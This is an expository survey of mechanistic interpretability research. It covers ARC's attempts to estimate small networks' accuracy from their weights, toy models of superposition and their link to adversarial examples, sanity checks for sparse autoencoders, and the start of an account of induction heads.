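$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\right), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n.$$

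Here $x_t$ is the number read at step $t$, counting from zero, and $h_t$ holds the values of the $d$ hidden neurons. The weights $W^{hi}$ determine how a new number affects each neuron, and $W^{hh}$ determines how the neurons affect one another at the next step. After all $n$ numbers, $W^{oh}$ turns the neurons' values into one logit per position, and the position with the highest logit is the network's answer. The network has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers. ARC wanted to explain why each network is so accurate on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

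### An explanation as an estimate

In ARC's view, an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming that it behaves much the same on the rest. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes $n$ bits as input. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, changing the estimate only for those hundred inputs, because nothing found in the network's structure suggests that the others are like them.

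A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One is to compare the squared error with the amount of computation. This is a demanding test because sampling is so cheap. The 432-parameter network needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications to process a sequence, and 10,000 random sequences are enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC nevertheless conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*. In its simplest form, the principle states that every network $M$ has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, from which an algorithm can produce an estimate $G$ with

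$$\left(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M(x)]$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from that many samples.

This version has a loophole, since the explanation could just state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, a context $c$, and requiring good estimates on average over randomly chosen contexts. A short explanation can't list a separate answer for every context, so it has to describe the structure that produces the answers. The principle remains unproved, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

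The other test, *surprise accounting*, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit, and a match that had a 1 in $2^{11}$ chance adds 11. The total includes the checks within the explanation and any surprise that remains afterwards about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training picks one set of weights out of a great many, so a full explanation should not need more coincidences than training had to bring about.

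### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC first rescaled its neurons, which does not affect the answers, so that the two input weights became +1 and −1. It was then able to build a perfect version by hand:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

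After the network reads both numbers, the first neuron holds $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and the second holds $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The weights of the trained network have the same signs but not exactly these sizes. Since ReLU switches neurons on and off, the plane of all pairs $(x_0, x_1)$ divides into six regions, bounded by rays from the origin. Within each region, the second logit minus the first is a linear function,

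$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

with both coefficients positive. It should be positive when $x_0$ is the larger number and negative when $x_1$ is. In four of the regions one number is always clearly larger, and $\Delta$ has the right sign as long as the right coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, so here the network has to tell nearly equal numbers apart. For that it needs $a_0 = a_1$, and the trained coefficients differ by about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

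The error rate follows from this difference. If the coefficients differ by a small fraction $\delta$, the line where the network changes its answer is tilted by $\delta/2$ radians from the line where it should. The pairs between the two lines, which the network gets wrong, form a thin wedge on each side of the origin. Together the wedges cover $\delta$ of the full $2\pi$ radians. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

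$$\frac{\delta}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a handful of operations for this, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

Surprise accounting gives the following bill:

| What ARC had to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in $W^{hh}$ is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
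| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the other 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons and deriving the form of $\Delta$ add no surprise, since neither depends on the outcome of training. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation gives the error rate almost exactly. ARC considers it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is enough for ARC to be "relatively comfortable" claiming full understanding.

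### Thirty-two parameters

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Describing them would eventually take more bits than the weights do, and the computation would take longer than sampling. The network with four neurons and three input numbers, which is 98.5 per cent accurate, is already deep enough that ARC would not accept a complete list of regions as an explanation. Its researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several similar ones.

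The researchers produced two estimates that use different symmetries and amounts of computation. A single estimate can be right by luck, so they added noise to the weights and measured the average squared error over many altered versions of the network. By this measure, the estimates roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but says this is less clear. The analysis also showed how to build a better version by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

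### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The third network reads ten numbers, has sixteen hidden neurons and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC did not attempt to list its regions and looked for features instead, as most interpretability researchers would. It found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. Approximately, and after rescaling, they follow these rules:

$$h^{(2)}_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(h^{(2)}_t + h^{(4)}_t\right), \qquad h^{(4)}_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(x_t - h^{(2)}_t - h^{(4)}_t\right).$$

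Let $m_t$ be the largest of the first $t$ numbers, or zero if they are all negative. Then after $t$ steps neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, $m_{t-1}$, and neuron 4 holds the latest increase, $m_t - m_{t-1}$. The proof is by induction. At the start, both neurons and the maximum are zero. If the claim is true after $t$ steps, the two neurons add up to $m_t$. At the next step, neuron 2 therefore becomes $m_t$, as it should. Neuron 4 becomes

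$$\text{ReLU}(x_t - m_t) = \max(x_t, m_t) - m_t = m_{t+1} - m_t,$$

so the claim is also true after $t+1$ steps.

Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on these two. Neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. ARC calls such values leave-one-out maxima. The table shows the values of all five neurons on the sequence from the start of this section, using the idealised weights.

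| Step | New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. At step 5, neuron 6 leaves out the 9, so the largest remaining number is 7. Subtracting the newest number, 5, gives 2. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate.

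ARC considers its explanation incomplete, although identifying five neurons and building a working reconstruction of the idea would be a good result by the usual standards of the field. Most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected and have no counterpart in the handmade network. The formulas for the five are only approximate, with larger errors for the more complex neurons. Deriving the 95.3 per cent from the weights requires working out how far off each of the sixteen neurons tends to be and how often that changes the final answer. A description such as "this neuron holds the largest number so far" can be true without providing either. ARC had no adequate estimate and posed an open challenge to match sampling on this network, averaged over noisy versions of its weights. It would regard success as a major research breakthrough.

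Two readers took up the challenge in the comments. One found that three quantities explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden layer: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce this pattern and had not examined ten other neurons.

The other reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, so no small circuit performs the task alone. Keane then used the network's linearity once the active neurons at each step are known. This allows the steps after the two largest numbers have arrived to be combined into a single matrix and studied with standard tools. The matrix behaves quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Someone replied by asking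 whether Keane could turn the analysis into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane reported getting close, but as of December 2026 no solution appears to be public.

### Estimates for random networks

ARC had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights, made only of layers of neurons, with no attention or recurrence. They wanted to estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

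This is easy for the first layer. If a neuron has input weights $w$, its total input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert$, so its average output after ReLU is exactly $\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,\lVert w\rVert$. After the first layer, the values are no longer normally distributed and the neurons are correlated, so Wu and colleagues describe each layer by its *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm computes all cumulants up to some order $K$ layer by layer and returns the mean at the end. For a fixed number of layers, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

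To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the best version of this algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$, but the group also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256. The algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order four. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

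The advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. Their typical error was below 30 per cent even for events expected only once in 100 times that many samples. At such low probabilities, sampling does worse than guessing zero.

None of this solves the 432-parameter network. The method starts from a normal distribution and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can make specific, more complicated departures important. ARC suspects the algorithm would need advice, updated with every training step, on which departures to track. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. Recurrent networks add another difficulty because they reuse the same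 weights at each step, and ARC expects even random ones to be much harder to estimate than the networks in this study.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest that ARC launched in 2026 with the platform AIcrowd, showed the method's weakness on deep networks. Contestants could use any approach, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first main round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

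*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, attributes this to errors in the estimated means, which pass through each layer without shrinking and so build up over 32 layers. Another contestant, jamesrahenry, compared the two approaches on networks of many shapes. Sampling overtook the analytic method at about 24 layers when the network was 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers when it was 1,024 wide. This fits the theory, which predicts that the analytic method has the advantage at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough.

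The organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep for the second round, to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, but no final results appear to be public as of early December. ARC's expectation was about the best possible algorithm, so the first round does not refute it. However, nobody has yet published a mechanistic method that wins on networks of that shape.

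### Whether an estimate amounts to understanding

ARC's standard seems stricter than necessary for understanding a network. Someone who knows what neurons 2 and 4 do can predict their values on a new sequence and work out what would happen if their connection were cut. This is real progress by the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, who ask whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict or control behaviour, even if nobody can derive the network's accuracy from it. In another respect ARC's standard is too lenient, because Wu's group can estimate the output of random networks very well, although these networks contain no learned algorithm to understand.

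ARC largely accepts the point, because it is not aiming for human understanding. It expects most networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for a person to grasp in full. The explanations it imagines are written in a formal language and may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read them to calculate the estimate. ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". The summary of a talk on this research, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

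ARC sets the standard so high because it wants to detect catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. It gives the example of a system that fails only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of failure is then $10^{-18}$, so finding a failure by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in total. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent, so a list of plausible features would not be enough.

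ARC argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. This argument is convincing about full understanding, and it is a good reason for ARC to use its standard. It does not show that everyone else should, because a researcher who wants to find the cause of one particular error may need much less.

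### Many explanations for one network

Researchers who would be satisfied with a human-sized account face a different problem, because several incompatible accounts may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

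The group first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one network with six hidden neurons.

Méloux and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. This test is stricter because the researcher intervenes, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checking whether the outputs match. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

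When the group widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one circuit with just one interpretation.

XOR is an unusually weak test of an explanation, because it has only four possible inputs apart from the noise added in training. Modular addition has 12,769 input pairs, so it rules out far more explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute up to four logical functions at once, which suggests that more demanding training allows fewer explanations. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

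Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations that all work. Under ARC's standard, too, two different explanations that lead to equally good estimates would be equally acceptable. For researchers who want to know which algorithm the network really uses, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria. One is that an explanation must account for every part of the network and causally justify anything it leaves out. ARC's partial account of the 432-parameter network would also fail this test, since it covers only five of the sixteen neurons.

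## Superposition in a model built to show it

The researchers who studied modular addition and AlgZoo knew what their networks did and had to find out how. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) started instead with a mechanism they suspected large networks use: superposition, or storing more features than a network has dimensions. They built a very small network to find out whether and under what conditions training would produce it. They made up the features themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to find.

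### Squeezing features into fewer dimensions

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers. Each stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a particular person's name in a text. The network compresses the list into a vector $h$ with only $m$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. To read that feature, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$. Any other active feature $j$ adds $W_i \cdot W_j$ times its own value to the reading. This interference is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. The bias $b$ shifts each reading before ReLU sets negative values to zero.

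Elhage and colleagues varied two properties of the data. *Sparsity*, $S$, is the probability that a feature is absent, meaning its value is zero. A present feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. *Importance*, $I_i$, is the weight on feature $i$'s squared error in the loss, $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$.

The network had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance, and how it stored them depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped only the least important. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

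A version of the model without ReLU always kept only the most important features, one per dimension. ReLU matters because it makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Most of the error from interference comes from inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

### When the network drops a feature

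The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present, and let the features have importance 1 and $I$, where $I$ is at most 1. The network can drop the second feature and always guess its average value, for an expected loss of $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias. It then makes errors only when both are present, and the expected loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. Storing both is better if

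$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

Two equally important features should therefore share the dimension if each is present less than 57 per cent of the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16 per cent. For very sparse features, the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to $p$ and the loss from interference in proportion to $p^2$, so enough sparsity always favours superposition.

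Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of such arrangements and trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance. Both methods showed a sharp boundary at which the best weights jump from one arrangement to another, and the group calls this a phase change.

To see which arrangements appear with many features, the group trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. It measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

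$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. The scores of the others clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
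| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. The group found the pattern almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly peculiar to the toy model. When features differ in sparsity, the shapes stretch or collapse into simpler ones. Features that often occur together end up at right angles, or side by side if there is no room, while features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposing directions.

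### A pentagon and its errors

Anyone who knows the arrangement can work out which inputs the network will get wrong. If five vectors of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle and numbered in order, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of $\cos 72° = 0.309$. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference between neighbours. The table shows what the network returns when the active features have the value 1.

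| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature active alone is recovered, though weakened by the bias. Two neighbours active together are recovered exactly, because their interference cancels the bias. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, the network outputs zero for both, because each reading is $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$, below the threshold of 0.309. Feature 2, which is absent, receives 0.309 from each of them and appears in the output with a strength of $0.618 - 0.309 = 0.309$.

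Someone who saw only the outputs could also work backwards from the pairs that survive to the order of the features around the circle. Difficulty alone would not explain the pattern, since every pair contains two equally strong features. These errors persist through training because they are rare. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, fewer than 4 per cent of inputs consist of two features that are not neighbours.

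A trained pentagon differs slightly from this idealised one. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated that the best pentagon for extremely sparse data has vectors of length 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. A single feature then leaks 0.14 into each of its neighbours. Features 1 and 3 still cancel each other out, and the false feature 2 is stronger than in the idealised pentagon, at 0.56.

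### From interference to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network err. Superposition could explain why such small changes work. An attacker can make a network detect an absent feature by adding a tiny amount of every feature that overlaps with it. Natural inputs rarely contain this combination, so training has not prepared the network for it.

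The strongest attack on feature $i$ changes each input in proportion to its overlap with $W_i$. For vectors of length 1, and leaving ReLU aside, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ shifts the reading by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{D_i}}.$$

The squared error is therefore proportional to $1/D_i$, the number of features per dimension. For a feature in a pentagon, the error is 2.5 times as large as for a feature with its own dimension. When Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with changes a tenth the size of an average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension.

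Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability with a more conventional attack, though vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. They also reversed the experiment by using adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as normal ones. This made the toy networks more robust and reduced their superposition.

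A stricter test is whether the arrangement predicts the form of an attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to sort inputs into more classes than the networks had dimensions. The last layer has one vector for each class, so the researchers could read the relevant directions from the weights. They derived the best attack from these directions and compared it with the attacks that a standard search method found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

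The account also explained why an attack on one network often works on another. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks carried over. When strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent carried over.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which classify photographs. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also pushes it towards or away from unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. When the researchers restricted the last layer to two dimensions on a ten-class task, the overlaps between class vectors predicted these side effects well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Interference between classes therefore explains little of how attacks work on a network with enough dimensions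 for all its classes. The restriction also reduced the network's accuracy from 89 to 59 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary.

The evidence from less artificial networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack also raised the number of active features from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could not show that it made the network vulnerable to attacks.

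In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They estimated how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. In networks with ample capacity for a simple task, adversarial training increased this number by up to a factor of two while making the networks more robust, so robustness does not always require less superposition. On harder tasks or in narrower networks, it cut the number by up to 60 per cent. The ResNet18 networks that Gorton and Lewis studied had to distinguish a thousand classes, so their result may belong with the harder tasks.

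### Fragile patterns in the data

An older explanation places the cause in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain many patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these *non-robust features*, but a classifier trained only for accuracy uses them like any others, so an attacker can fool it by reversing them.

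Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The group altered each training image so that a standard classifier mistook it for another class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set seemed mislabelled, since a picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". The group trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. It reached 63.3 per cent accuracy when the wrong labels were random, far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. It still reached 43.7 per cent in a harder version, where each class was always given the same wrong label, so the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

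If the alterations had exploited only a quirk of the first classifier, the second network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack works by activating combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, so a network could also learn something real from it if their explanation is right. The experiment is therefore consistent with both explanations.

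The two groups disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the pattern in the data and on the changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that matter for the decision.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two views by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack together. Elimadi gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and labelled the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity tested, while normal training dropped none at the two highest levels. The explanation is plausible, but the design made this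 result likely, because the attacks were several times larger than any weak feature could be and a weak feature contributed about 900 times less to the loss than a strong one.

Neither view has to explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

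### Sparse autoencoders

For interpretability, the toy model's main consequence was a method. If a large model stores features in overlapping directions, looking at single neurons will not reveal them. Elhage and colleagues suggested searching a trained model's activations for a larger set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

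$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad h' = \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h-h'\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the model's activations, and $z_i$ is the strength of the corresponding feature. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most $z_i$ at zero. The toy model represents many features in few dimensions, and the autoencoder is trained to recover them.

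The method works on very large models. Bereska and colleagues report that Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and that OpenAI obtained similar results with GPT-4. Steering with such features changed the models' behaviour predictably. Researchers later used related methods to trace invented facts and misjudged line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

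It is hard to tell whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues found that when the penalty is too weak, a larger autoencoder keeps splitting features into finer ones, so the number it finds is weak evidence about the model. Practical results were also disappointing. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority after simple probes did better at detecting harmful requests.

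Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well:

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting properties of the input from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
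| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests therefore don't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Part of the problem is the tests themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an experiment on an autoencoder for Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. Shuffling the directions $d_i$, so that each feature had the wrong one, did not change the scores on three of six benchmarks, because those three use only the encoder. But an autoencoder with a random encoder scored well below the trained one on all six. This is consistent with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, who randomised only one part and trained the rest. Training clearly adds something, but it is hard to tell from common tests what it adds.

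*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two autoencoders can perform equally well and still find different features. Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem with circuits, where many explanations pass the same test. Sparse autoencoders are still useful for suggesting what a model may represent, but researchers have to test each suggestion by intervening in the model, and they cannot assume the list of features is complete.

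Even a correct list of features would not be enough to explain a whole model, because overlap also produces connections between features that serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and describe them as a central problem in moving from explaining single responses to explaining a model in general.

### Whether real networks use superposition

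Elhage and colleagues chose the data, the network and the loss, so finding superposition there proves nothing about other networks. But the design did not guarantee the result, since the same network showed no superposition when features were dense or when it had no ReLU. The toy model shows that training can produce superposition if a network has too few dimensions for its features and the features are sparse enough. The remaining question is whether real networks meet these conditions.

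Many features of language are probably sparse, meaning that they rarely appear. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public profile, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Dimensions are also scarce. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. With more tokens than dimensions, the token vectors cannot all be at right angles. This does not show that each token is a separate feature, since many token vectors could be mixtures of a smaller number of shared features.

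Evidence from inside language models is less direct. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for more than 100 features with probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), this work found many features in superposition in early layers and neurons dedicated to a single high-level feature in middle layers. The toy model also produces both superposition and dedicated neurons. But neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise without superposition, so this agreement is only moderate support.

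Cases where the toy model predicts *no* superposition are a better test, because a method that finds it everywhere would fail them. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that sort or reverse a sequence, tasks in which most features are active on every input. Even as the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks never stored more than about one feature per dimension. Below that limit, performance declined and then collapsed. The same measure applied to Pythia-70M, a small language model, gave thousands of effective features in one early layer, several times the layer's number of dimensions. The exact count depends on the autoencoder, but the toy model predicts this contrast with the sorting networks.

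These findings make superposition in language models likely but not certain. They provide no evidence that the features form pentagons or tetrahedra, and Elhage and colleagues doubted that this geometry would carry over from toy models. The best evidence that superposition can be used to predict specific errors comes from the image classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, where the last layer's weights give the relevant directions. Making such predictions from the middle layers of a language model would require a reliable way to find the features there, which sparse autoencoders do not yet provide.

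## Small language models as stand-ins for large ones

Unlike the toy models described so far, which work on artificial data, small language models learn from ordinary text, so researchers can hope that the mechanisms they find there also exist in large ones. The best-known test concerns induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers worked out the mechanism in a two-layer model and then looked for it in models with billions of weights.

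### How two heads continue a pattern

Elhage and colleagues' 2021 study of small transformers without MLPs began with one-layer models. An attention head in such a model can only connect three tokens: an earlier token, the current one and the next one. For example, if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely.

This limit causes errors that the group could identify from the weights. One part of a head determines which earlier token it attends to, and a separate part determines which next tokens that attention makes more likely. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The group often found such errors but did not measure how much they harmed the model's performance.

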